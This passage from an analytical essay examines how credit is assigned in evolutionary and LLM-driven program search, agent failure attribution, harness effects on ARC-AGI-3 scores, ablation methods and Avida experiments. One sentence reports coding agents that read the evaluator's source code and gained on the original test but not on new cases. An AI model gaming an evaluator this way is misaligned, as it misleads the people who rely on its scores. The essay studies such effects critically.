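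Profit sharing, an alternative, waits until the end of an episode and then adjusts every rule that fired according to the reward received. In the same example, R4's strength fell to 4, and the average reward was 628 out of a possible 650, compared with 526 for the bucket brigade. However, the system has to remember which rules fired, and someone has to decide where an episode begins and ends. *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* also describes profit sharing as typically performing clearly better but needing more memory. *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* (Liepins et al., 1989) reports better results on simple mazes from a hybrid of the bucket brigade and other methods.

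Grefenstette also ran a harder test with eight decisions per episode and a maximum reward of 1,000.

| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 250 |
| Classifier system with bucket brigade | 468 |
| Classifier system with profit sharing | 632 |
| Evolving whole lists of rules, with no scores for single rules | 724 |
| The same, with profit sharing to choose between rules | 791 |
| The same, with bucket brigade strengths used to group rules | 943 |

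The fourth system beat both classifier systems without scoring any individual rule. Grefenstette cautions that the classifier results depend on settings nobody had much experience tuning, but they show that explicit credit can be worse than none. The best system uses bucket-brigade strengths to group rules that work together. The strengths were more useful for this than for measuring each rule's worth. Rules that fire in the same chain tend towards the same strength, as in the three-rule example. Sorting a list by strength therefore puts cooperating rules next to each other, where crossover is likely to pass them on together.

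### Reusable subprograms

In genetic programming, subprograms are the natural candidates for a separate score. Koza's automatically defined functions, from the early 1990s, let each evolved program carry its own function definitions alongside its main body. The body can call a function several times, and evolution changes both. But the function has no score of its own. *PACE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is part of the program being evolved, so it disappears when selection discards that program.

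A few years later, Justinian Rosca and Dana Ballard tried to identify code worth keeping. Their system examined offspring that had improved on their parents, found small blocks of code that ran often, and turned them into subroutines available to the whole population. Improvement over a parent and frequent execution are only indirect evidence that a block is useful. If the block was already in the parent, its presence alone doesn't explain why the child did better, and a block can run thousands of times without affecting the output.

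Krzysztof Krawiec and Una-May O'Reilly's behavioural programming identifies useful subprograms from the intermediate values a program computes. Suppose the target is x², and a program computes (x × x) × 0. Its output is wrong unless x is 0, so its fitness is poor, but its subprogram x × x computes exactly the right values. The method records the intermediate values at every point in the program on every test case, then trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the correct output from them. The subprograms whose values the model uses are worth saving for other programs.

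This can save good code from a bad program, which fitness alone can't do. However, it measures only what a subprogram could contribute. Here, x × x contributes nothing to its own program, and it would help another program only if that program could use it.

### A pool of functions that outlives its programs

PACE, Xie and colleagues' system for evolution driven by language models, tests functions by moving them between programs. It keeps a permanent pool of functions, each with a fixed implementation, so a changed version counts as a new function. PACE gets some functions by asking the language model for something different from the best functions so far, and others by extracting a computation from a program that has just set a record. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a computation doesn't show it was responsible for the record, and they leave that question to later trials.

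In an insertion trial, PACE picks a function from the pool and tells the language model to write a child program that calls it and still calls the pool functions the parent uses. The trial counts as a success if the child scores higher than the parent, and as a failure if the child ties, scores lower or crashes. If the model doesn't include the function, the trial doesn't count.

PACE models each function's unknown success rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Both start at 1, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. A success adds 1 to the first parameter and a failure adds 1 to the second. Suppose the parent scores 80 and the child scores 83. This counts as a success, so the function's distribution goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), and its estimated success rate, the first parameter divided by the sum of both, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the child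 had scored 80, this would have counted as a failure, giving Beta(1, 2) and an estimate of 1/3.

PACE chooses the next function by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number from each eligible function's distribution and picks the function with the highest number. A function with one success, at Beta(2, 1), beats one at Beta(1, 1) two times in three, so the others still have a good chance. New functions also get a short period of guaranteed trials.

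PACE has three other ways of producing a child:

- Replacement swaps out the parent's function with the lowest estimated success rate and credits or blames the new one.
- Refinement keeps the same functions but changes how the program uses them, so no function gets credit.
- Crossover combines functions from two parents, taking at least one from each. It also gives no credit, because several functions change hosts at once and a single score can't separate their effects.

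The reasoning that rules out credit for crossover also applies, to a lesser extent, to insertion. The language model may reorganise the rest of the program to fit the new function in, and the score may have improved because of that reorganisation rather than the function. A useful control would be to ask the model to revise the same parent without adding a function and see how often that succeeds. Refinement already produces children like this, so a function's success rate could be compared with the rate for refinement on similar parents. With replacement, a useless function will also look good if the one it replaced was harmful.

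The estimates also mix easy and hard trials. Improving on a weak parent early in a run is usually easier than improving on a strong one later, but both successes count the same. A function introduced early may therefore keep a high estimate mostly because of when it was tested. The estimates also count a gain of 0.01 the same as a gain of 10.

Xie and colleagues tested PACE on two control tasks and two versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. On a car-racing task, PACE's best program scored 98.9 on new tracks, compared with 84.2 for the best competing method that evolves programs with a language model. This result is evidence for the whole system, so the most relevant comparison is with a version of PACE that picks functions from the pool at random.

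| Version | Racing (higher is better) | Route length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACE | 92.4 ± 7.7 | 5.805 ± 0.014 |
| Random choice of function | 85.1 ± 9.2 | 5.815 ± 0.025 |
| No refinement | 79.4 ± 9.6 | 5.832 ± 0.025 |

These are training scores over three runs, and the spreads for full PACE and random choice overlap on both tasks. Xie and colleagues say random choice causes a severe drop on both, but the difference in route length is 0.010, and they dismiss a difference of 0.009 in the same table as noise. Removing refinement, which assigns no credit, hurt performance more than random choice did. The results are at most weak evidence that Thompson sampling helps on the racing task, and they don't test whether the estimated success rates are accurate.

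The racing program that scored a perfect 100 in training shows how little one can infer from a function's presence in a winning program. It calls three functions in turn. The first computes steering, gas and brake. The second is supposed to limit the gas to 0.5 in sharp turns at high speed, but the first has already set it below 0.5 in those conditions, so the limit has no effect. The second function also releases the brake if the car was just braking. If that braking was harder than 0.5, the third function reapplies the brake at half its previous level.

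Names and descriptions are also unreliable guides to what a component does. In the best program for a walking robot, one function is meant to stabilise the legs when a foot touches the ground, but one of the two "contact" signals it reads is actually how fast the left knee is turning.

The main limitation of PACE, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge, is that it scores functions separately and so may miss strong interactions between them. If two functions are useful only together, both can fail their individual trials, and PACE may then try them less and less often.

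### Logging every edit

Component-aware feedback, the method of Lin and colleagues, shows the language model a log of past edits and their effects, but does not keep a running score for each function.

The prompt normally includes the ten most recent edits from the log, with each child compared with its parent. When the search stalls, the system compares programs with the seed program instead. An edit may have lowered the score of a strong parent even though the line of descent still scores far above the seed, in which case the general direction may be worth pursuing.

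The document-ranking programs use a language model to reorder their search results. Lin and colleagues evolved them on the twelve datasets of the BRIGHT benchmark and scored them with nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher positions.

One logged edit changed two functions, added a constant called STRIDE, cut another called WINDOW from 25 to 15, and altered how the main function used them. The score rose from 0.294 to 0.383. The score is the best score possible with the retrieved documents multiplied by the fraction of it that the reordering achieved. The first factor stayed at 0.481 while the second rose from 0.611 to 0.796, so all the gain came from reordering. It is still unclear which change to that stage helped, and the number of language model calls per query also rose from 1 to 18, which might explain much of the improvement.

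In another entry, the score fell by 0.009 after changes to two functions. The search scored each program on only 62 queries, so a drop of about 0.55 on one query would be enough to cause this. The language model reading the log might conclude that the edit was harmful when it was close to neutral.

Across the twelve datasets, the method averaged 0.346 on held-out queries, compared with 0.323 for AdaEvolve, the system it builds on, a gain of 7.2%. On ten datasets, it matched AdaEvolve's final training score after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations. It scored lower than AdaEvolve on held-out queries for three datasets: psychology by 1.3%, the programming-language dataset pony by 7.0%, and the mathematics dataset aops by 26.4%. On aops, both methods finished below the seed program on held-out queries, so the search was overfitting with either method's feedback.

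The new programs scored higher but also used more tokens per query, 71,800 compared with 53,700 for AdaEvolve's. Retrieving more documents improves the ranking, and an objective that measures only quality rewards that improvement without counting the extra tokens. When Lin and colleagues included token use in the objective, their method scored 0.305 with about 12,700 tokens, compared with 0.296 and 14,200 for AdaEvolve.

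Lin and colleagues also used three datasets to separate the effect of showing extra metrics from the effect of linking those metrics to components.

| Version | Biology | LeetCode | TheoremQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.581 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| Extra metrics only | 0.635 | 0.208 | 0.302 | 0.382 |
| Extra metrics linked to components | 0.613 | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.403 |

On average, each step accounts for about half the gain. But the version without the links did better on biology, and all three datasets are ones where the full method had beaten AdaEvolve. With three runs each, I put more weight on the overall gain than on this even split.

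The linked version could have a clear advantage even if its links were wrong, because the log also lists what has been tried, which could stop the model from repeating itself. A good test would be to keep the same log but shuffle which components are linked to which results. If the search did just as well, the benefit would come from something other than accurate credit.

On packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii, the method scored 2.617, no better than AdaEvolve's 2.619. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the task having only one metric, so the log adds little to the score changes AdaEvolve already shows. That fits the document example, where most of the information that located the improvement came from the separate metrics.

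### Testing combinations of edits

HERO doesn't ask the language model to infer credit from past results. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* that a finite history of scores is compatible with too many explanations.

Their proof assumes that each program has a hidden quality and that an unknown function converts quality into a score. If that function can be anything, its values at a few points don't constrain its value elsewhere. Programs with qualities of 1 and 2 might score 10 and 20, but one with a quality of 3 could still score 30 or 0. For the same reason, the history can't determine which of two new programs is better.

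The proof is correct but depends heavily on the function being unrestricted. Fu and colleagues note that even a limit on how fast the score can change with quality would invalidate the proof. If scores had no regularity, there would also be little reason to use good programs as parents. The result concerns predictions about untested programs, which is a different problem from dividing up the credit for a program whose variants one can run. It gives reason to distrust confident explanations from a short log, but it doesn't show that such logs are useless.

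HERO shows the language model the task and the current program, without any scores, and asks for several small edits to separate parts of the code. It then evaluates combinations of these edits and keeps the best. Suppose three edits would change the score by +5, +3 and −10, and their effects add up. Applying all three lowers the score by 2, so an ordinary search would reject the whole batch, which Fu and colleagues call the weakest-link effect. Testing all eight combinations shows that the first two edits together raise the score by 8.

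This is much better evidence about the edits than a log of past changes, because the combinations all start from the same program and differ only in which edits they include. It also works when the edits' effects aren't additive, since HERO runs each combination instead of predicting its score. Edits to separate regions of code can't conflict as text, but their effects can still interact, although Fu and colleagues say such edits can't interfere. For example, a change to the learning rate can interact strongly with a change to the number of training steps. With every combination tested, one could measure that interaction, but HERO only has to find the best combination, so it doesn't have to work out what each edit contributed.

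The number of combinations doubles with each edit, so ten edits would require 1,024 evaluations. When that is too many, HERO tests a sample of the combinations or uses an evaluator that needs less compute. It also first applies each edit alone and discards any that crash, which saves time but can discard edits that depend on each other. If one edit renames a function and another updates the call to it, each will crash alone and HERO will discard both.

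HERO did especially well on the board game Othello. Its program won 85% of games against a hard opponent, while programs from the competing systems won at most 15%. But those comparisons gave each system the same number of steps, and one HERO step can include many evaluations. The ablation is more informative about the method. When the researchers applied each batch of edits as a whole instead of testing combinations, the win rate fell to 44%, and the average over four game tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Testing combinations clearly helped, although this comparison also doesn't hold the number of evaluations constant.

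Choosing the best of many combinations also favours lucky ones. When HERO estimated win rates from only a few games, the training win rate stayed close to 100% but the win rate in separate test games was lower. Adding more games soon closed most of the gap. Scores that rank good combinations above bad ones are usually enough to steer the search, but the winning score shouldn't be read as a measurement of how much the edits help.

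Fu and colleagues also removed the scored examples from the prompts of OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, and found that performance hardly changed. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that more feedback helped. OpenEvolve's examples are whole programs with scores, and Lin and colleagues started from the premise that language models struggle to extract lessons from those. The two results could both be right if models make little use of raw scores but more use of a log of what changed.

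### Modules in language-model programs

Programs that make several calls to a language model pose a similar problem. One call might write a search query, another summarise the documents, and a third answer the question. If the answer is wrong, any of the three prompts could be the cause. Lin and colleagues mention four systems that assign credit to the individual calls.

MIPRO tries different combinations of instructions and examples across the modules, then fits a statistical model that predicts the whole program's score from those choices. TextGrad has a language model criticise the output and passes the criticism back through the earlier steps, much as training sends gradients back through a neural network. Trace records how each intermediate result led to the next and gives that record to a language model along with the feedback. GEPA has a language model read the record of a run, reflect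 on what went wrong, and rewrite a module's prompt.

MIPRO assigns credit by varying the modules and measuring the result, which is closer to an experiment, though its statistical model can still miss interactions in untried combinations. The other three rely on a language model's diagnosis, which can use details that a score leaves out, such as a search query that omitted the key word in the question. But the third call might have answered wrongly even with the right documents, and finding out requires correcting the query and rerunning the later steps.

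## Recorded runs and deployed systems: which changes and parts mattered

Once a search has finished, anyone who kept its programs and prompts can go back to a step, change one thing and run it again. Reading the record is rarely enough to find which changes mattered. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) gave eight engineers and researchers a recorded run of 50 programs to explore. The participants consistently reported that the code and scores didn't convey the strategy behind each program.

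To experiment on such records, Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoTrace, a dataset of searches in which a language model wrote the edits, and EvoReplay, a software package that reruns parts of those searches under changed conditions.

EvoTrace contains 121 runs on 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten are optimisation problems from programming contests. The runs use four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 different programs. For each program, the dataset includes the source code, the parent, the prompt that produced it and the evaluator's output.

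The line of descent from a run's starting program to its best program is short, with a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that runs use most of their budget on branches that don't lead to the best program. But prompts in these frameworks can also include programs other than the parent as examples, and a family tree that records only parents doesn't credit those programs for useful ideas they gave the model.

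### Which edits raised the score

To classify the edits the searches made, the researchers had a language model compare every program with its parent and give each edit one or more of nine labels. "Hyperparameter tuning" means changing only numerical constants. "Architectural change" means replacing a core block of code with a different approach, "efficiency" means computing the same result faster, and "external dependency" means adding or removing an imported library.

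Tuning was the most common label, but other kinds of edits were more likely to raise the score. The study measures this with an odds ratio. If one in five ordinary edits raises the score, the odds are 1 to 4. A kind of edit with an odds ratio of 2 has twice those odds, 1 to 2, so one in three raises the score.

| Label | Number of edits | Odds ratio for raising the score |
|---|---|---|
| External dependency | 104 | 3.58 |
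| Efficiency | 464 | 1.61 |
| Architectural change | 1,075 | 1.55 |

The highest figure, for external dependency, is also the least reliable, because validation failed for that category alone, according to the main text. The paper's first author checked the model's labels by labelling 200 edits without seeing its answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits, and the average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a respectable 0.77. The appendix cited for details gives only these overall figures, so readers cannot tell how many of the 104 labels are wrong.

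Even a correct label wouldn't show that the import caused the improvement, because 67% of edits have at least two labels. In the paper's example of an external dependency, the new program imports two libraries for numerical optimisation and scores 0.991 higher than its parent. But the edit is also an architectural change, and it appears to have replaced a placeholder where the user was meant to paste a program. If so, almost any working program would have been an improvement.

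Tuning also looks better when measured by its share of the edits leading to the final best programs, which is 1.27 times its share of all edits. This is consistent with the odds ratios, because after a structural change makes a line of programs promising, the search can make many small gains by adjusting constants. Some of the tuning may also have hitchhiked on useful code changes, since a single edit often changes constants and code together.

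All these figures also depend on the score being a good measure of quality. For the contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public tests and rescored them on the contest's private ones. Of 30 combinations of framework and problem, 9 improved on the private tests, 9 got worse and 12 stayed the same. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. An edit can therefore earn credit during the search even though it makes the program worse at its real task.

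### Code that keeps coming back

The searches often restored code they had already deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Four iterations later the search restored the old line, and it later deleted and restored that line again.

The main text describes these lines as byte-identical, but according to the appendix, the 30% also includes lines that match except for their numbers, as well as changes to comments and blank space. The share of exact repeats is therefore lower. The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is expected because deleted lines accumulate, so a new line has more to match.

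A line that keeps returning may reflect the language model's habits rather than the line's usefulness. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested for such habits by removing selection. They asked a model to modify a small program for steering an agent around a grid, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program and never measured fitness.

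They ran 150 of these chains, with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. To separate changes in structure from changes in detail, they reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the loops and conditions but ignores which way the agent turns or what it checks for. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps. The traditional mutation of genetic programming, which replaces a random branch with a random new one, produced about 143 on average.

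The number of skeletons in a chain depended heavily on the wording of the request. Chains averaged 1.7 skeletons when the researchers asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when they asked for "exploratory modifications". Part of the contrast with random mutation may therefore arise because the model was asked for small changes and made them. The number also varied by model, from as few as one skeleton with Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, although these comparisons used only one chain for each model and prompt. The programming language was also tiny, and a model might vary its code more in a language such as Python.

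The chains converged without any selection, so convergence in a real search is no evidence that the surviving code is good. A fragment's spread has to be compared with a baseline, such as how common the fragment becomes when the same model and prompts run without selection, because only the spread above that baseline could reflect fitness.

### Replaying a breakthrough

An edit that produces a new best score might be a lucky find, or the prompt might have made a good edit likely. For each of 36 such edits, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the saved prompt to a language model ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, and almost none were identical to the original. Their median score was 0.76 times the original's.

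The researchers conclude that the gain, though not the particular program, is broadly reproducible from the prompt. Some of the credit given to the edit would then belong to the prompt's contents, such as the parent program and the feedback on earlier attempts.

A replay can reach 76% of the original score without recovering any of the gain. If the parent scored 80 and the breakthrough scored 100, a replay that scores 76 has done worse than the parent. In one of the four cases listed, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but the paper describes the pattern as "parent-revert", which suggests that they recovered little or none of the improvement. Two of the cases have "neutral" and "regress" in their names, so some of the 36 events may not have been improvements. Dividing the replay's gain over the parent by the original gain would give a more informative figure.

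### The tuning gap

Pelleriti and colleagues also asked how much of a run's progress came from better constants instead of better algorithms. They write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ is the list of its adjustable constants. Keeping a structure s₀ fixed and searching for its best constants gives a tuning ceiling,

f\*_BO(s₀) = max over θ of f(s₀(θ)),

where BO stands for Bayesian optimisation, the method they use for the search. The tuning gap is the difference between the best score of the whole evolutionary run and this ceiling:

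Δ(s₀) = f\*_evo − f\*_BO(s₀)

If s₀ comes from halfway through a run and the gap is zero or negative, tuning the constants in s₀ achieves at least as much as the rest of the run did.

To estimate the ceiling, a language model picks up to eight constants and suggests a range for each. The software tries eight random settings, then uses a statistical model of the earlier results to choose 16 more that look promising. The estimate is the best of the 24 scores, so the true ceiling may be higher.

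Tuning 36 programs from the middle of runs raised the scores of 22, left 8 unchanged and lowered 6. Scores could fall because the 24 settings need not include the original one. For 15 of the programs, the paper also compares the tuned version with the final best program of the same run. The tuned version matched or beat the final program in 13 cases, with a median difference of 0.025. The largest difference was on a geometry problem, where the run reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

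This is good evidence that a short numerical search could have done most of what the later iterations of these runs did. It doesn't show that the whole run's improvement came from constants, because the intermediate programs already contained whatever structure the search had found by then. Tuning the starting program in the same way would show how much that structure contributed.

Tuning could also raise the number of restarts to as much as ten times its original value, and the number of iterations to as much as five times. Some tuned programs may therefore have scored higher because they ran for longer. Reporting running times alongside the scores would help check this.

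### Elaborate searches and simple ones

Credit for a good program may also belong to the search procedure that found it. Systems such as ShinkaEvolve have many parts, including rules for choosing parents and for rejecting programs that are too similar to earlier ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares such systems with two methods that have almost none of these parts. Random sampling uses a language model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, gives the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and generates another batch. The selection doesn't favour programs that scored well.

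| Tasks | Elaborate system | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 programming-contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

All methods had the same budget within each group of tasks. For the mathematical problems it was $20 each, which paid for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the result on any one problem could easily change if the run were repeated. Random sampling did poorly in the machine-learning competitions, so seeing earlier programs seems to help there. But a method that chooses parents at random does about as well as ShinkaEvolve, which makes it hard to credit ShinkaEvolve's success to its rules for choosing parents.

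Gideoni and colleagues traced some of the credit to the people who set up the search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and hints such as placing circles at the corners. With that prompt, all three runs matched the system's published result, but with a minimal prompt only one of three did. On another problem, where lower is better, every method they tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that it was easier to optimise and covered more possible solutions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

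Access to the evaluator can give a system undeserved credit. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Belongs* that coding agents that could read the evaluator's source code scored an average of 0.093 higher on the original signal-processing test, but only 0.009 higher on new kinds of signal.

### Which agent caused the failure

Many systems divide a task among several language-model agents, such as one that browses the web, one that writes code and one that checks the answer. When such a team fails, its developers want to know which agent was responsible and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can work this out from the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems.

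A mistake counts as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This definition applies a test of necessity to a step instead of a component. If a log contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one gets the blame.

The definition keeps the steps before the mistake unchanged and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". If that means correcting every later mistake, the definition can identify the wrong step as decisive. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 3 and fixes it at step 4, and another agent makes a fatal arithmetic error at step 9. Correcting step 3 and everything after it leads to success, so the harmless misspelling counts as the decisive mistake. A better test would correct only step 3 and let the agents continue from there, with several reruns because agents don't behave the same way every time.

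In practice, three experts chose the labels by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Accuracy on this dataset therefore measures agreement with the experts' judgement, which nobody checked by rerunning the systems.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the only hand-designed team, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. That team has five agents, so a random guess would name the right agent about a fifth of the time but would almost never name the right step in a long log. An agent can also act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

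Later methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an accuracy of 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step. Its method filters the log down to a few candidate steps before another method makes the final choice, and this filtering accounts for 8.1 points of the step accuracy. Newer language models alone don't seem to be enough. *ReCast* (2026) tested three models from 2026 with one of Zhang and colleagues' original methods, which reads the log step by step and stops at the first mistake. The models found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of failures.

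A perfect score may not be a sensible goal, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, have more than one acceptable answer. Some of these datasets also include failures that researchers caused by planting an error, so they know the right answer in advance. That makes the labels more reliable, provided that the log contains no clues that identify the planted error. *BLADE* (2026) removes such clues before testing.

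### The model and the software around it

Even a system with a single model has other parts that affect its score. One is the harness, the software that passes a task to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier work it can still see. In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover.

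The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
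|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but the gap between the harnesses depends on the effort setting. It is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness but only 0.6 with the adapter. Preserved reasoning may save the model from working the game out again on every turn, so that extra effort is no longer needed. Alternatively, extra effort may still help but be unable to raise a score that is already close to 100%.

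OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They give no score for either change alone, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

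OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and they learn to rely on it. The Standard harness removes that reasoning, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean that the model is bad at learning games. But the Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, which is why ARC Prize reports both results.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The headline overstates the harness's role, though. Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its history condensed in OpenAI's test, and it reached only 38.3%, so the harness can't fully explain Astra's score.

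How much of the 92.1-point difference is credited to the model and how much to the harness can depend on which is changed first, just as a part's credit in the three-part program depended on when it was added. Changing the model first raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, which credits the model with 54.9 points and the harness with the other 37.2. Changing the harness first could give a different split, but calculating it would require Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. The nearest available figure is the 25 points that Sol gained on the public games.

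## Removing one component at a time

Ablation tests a component by disabling it, running the program again and comparing the scores. It needs only the finished program and an evaluator, so it works on both evolved code and neural networks. The result depends on what the investigator removes, what replaces it, what the comparison measures, and which inputs the program runs on.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the ablated network's predictions with those of the intact network. This measures how much a component affects behaviour, so removing a component that caused mistakes counts as a loss. Comparing the predictions with the correct answers would count the removal as a gain.

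The choice of inputs matters because many components affect the output only occasionally. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that an attention head usually makes a large contribution to the answer on only a small share of tokens. They therefore based much of their analysis on the 2% of tokens where each head contributes most. Averaging over all text would make a specialised head look unimportant.

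### What to put in the gap

A programmer can delete a line of code, but the program may then crash for an uninformative reason, such as a later line using a variable that the deleted line created. A component of a neural network can't simply be deleted, because later layers require a vector of fixed length from each component. The investigator has to supply a replacement vector, and Li and Janson compare the common choices.

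Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation also takes the output from another input, but one that matches the original except for the information under study. Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, uses a constant chosen to keep the network's predictions as close as possible to the originals.

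Replacing a component's output can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion removes information the component carried, which is the effect the investigator wants to measure. Spoofing introduces false information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or give later layers a combination of signals that no training input produced.

Suppose a unit outputs 8 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. Replacing the unit's output with zero gives later layers a value the unit never produces, so training has not shaped how they respond to it. The mean, 10, never occurs either, though it lies between the two real values. A value taken from another input is always 8 or 12, but it may indicate a plural subject while the rest of the network's activity indicates a singular one. The optimal constant is chosen only for its effect on the network's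 predictions, so it could be 9.7, which the unit also never outputs.

Li and Janson separate the damage caused by deletion from the damage caused by spoofing. None of the four replacement values (zero, the mean, a random input's value and the optimal constant) carries information about the current input, so each one deletes that information completely. The optimal constant does the least damage by definition, so any extra damage from the others must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Anna and Tom.

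| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, so most of the damage it measured came from spoofing. The correlations are weaker evidence for the new method, because counterfactual ablation has its own flaws and isn't ground truth. Counterfactual ablation also needs a suitable matched input, which is easy to make by swapping names but may not exist for a more general behaviour.

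Replacements that disrupt the model least can also hide a component's contribution. If, on every test sentence, a head signals that a name comes next, its average output over those sentences is that same signal. Mean ablation then leaves the signal in place and the head appears useless, while zero ablation removes the signal. Optimal ablation has the same problem, since the best constant will be close to the signal too. Averaging over more varied text would avoid this, but the replacement would be less natural. The replacement value also affects scores for whole circuits, as later sections describe.

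### Knockouts in Avida

The best-known ablations of evolved programs come from Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Programs ran faster if they computed any of nine logic functions on their inputs. The speedup ranged from 2 times for the simplest functions to 32 times for the hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings of bits agree. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

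In one of these populations, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in turn with a null instruction, which does nothing when executed, so the program stayed the same length. They then retested all the functions. Replacing any one of 35 instructions stopped the program from performing EQU. The program differed from its parent by a single mutation, but crediting EQU to that mutation alone would ignore the other 34 instructions, most of which had arisen through earlier mutations.

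The mutation just before that one had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, a simple function, and cut its fitness by more than half. To test whether it had survived only by hitchhiking on the valuable mutation that followed, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had become essential one step after it appeared, even though any log of scores would show it as seriously harmful.

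Five of the 23 populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and reversing it destroyed EQU in three of them. This sample is small and covers only the last step before EQU. The mutations were essential only to those programs, since other populations reached EQU without them. Still, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found a similar pattern in simulated RNA molecules in *From Bad to Good*. Mutations that were harmful at first accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones, partly because they became beneficial while spreading.

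The knockouts can also miss instructions. One program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write by hand used 19. The evolved program was partly redundant, so replacing one instruction at a time didn't reveal everything it used. Single removals also undercount in the three-part program, identifying only C as necessary even though the program needs at least two parts to work.

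Lenski and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they varied the functions rewarded during evolution. When they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 34% of populations, compared with 46% when they rewarded everything, a difference that could be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations. EQU therefore needed rewards for some simpler functions, though no particular one was necessary.

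### Code that does nothing

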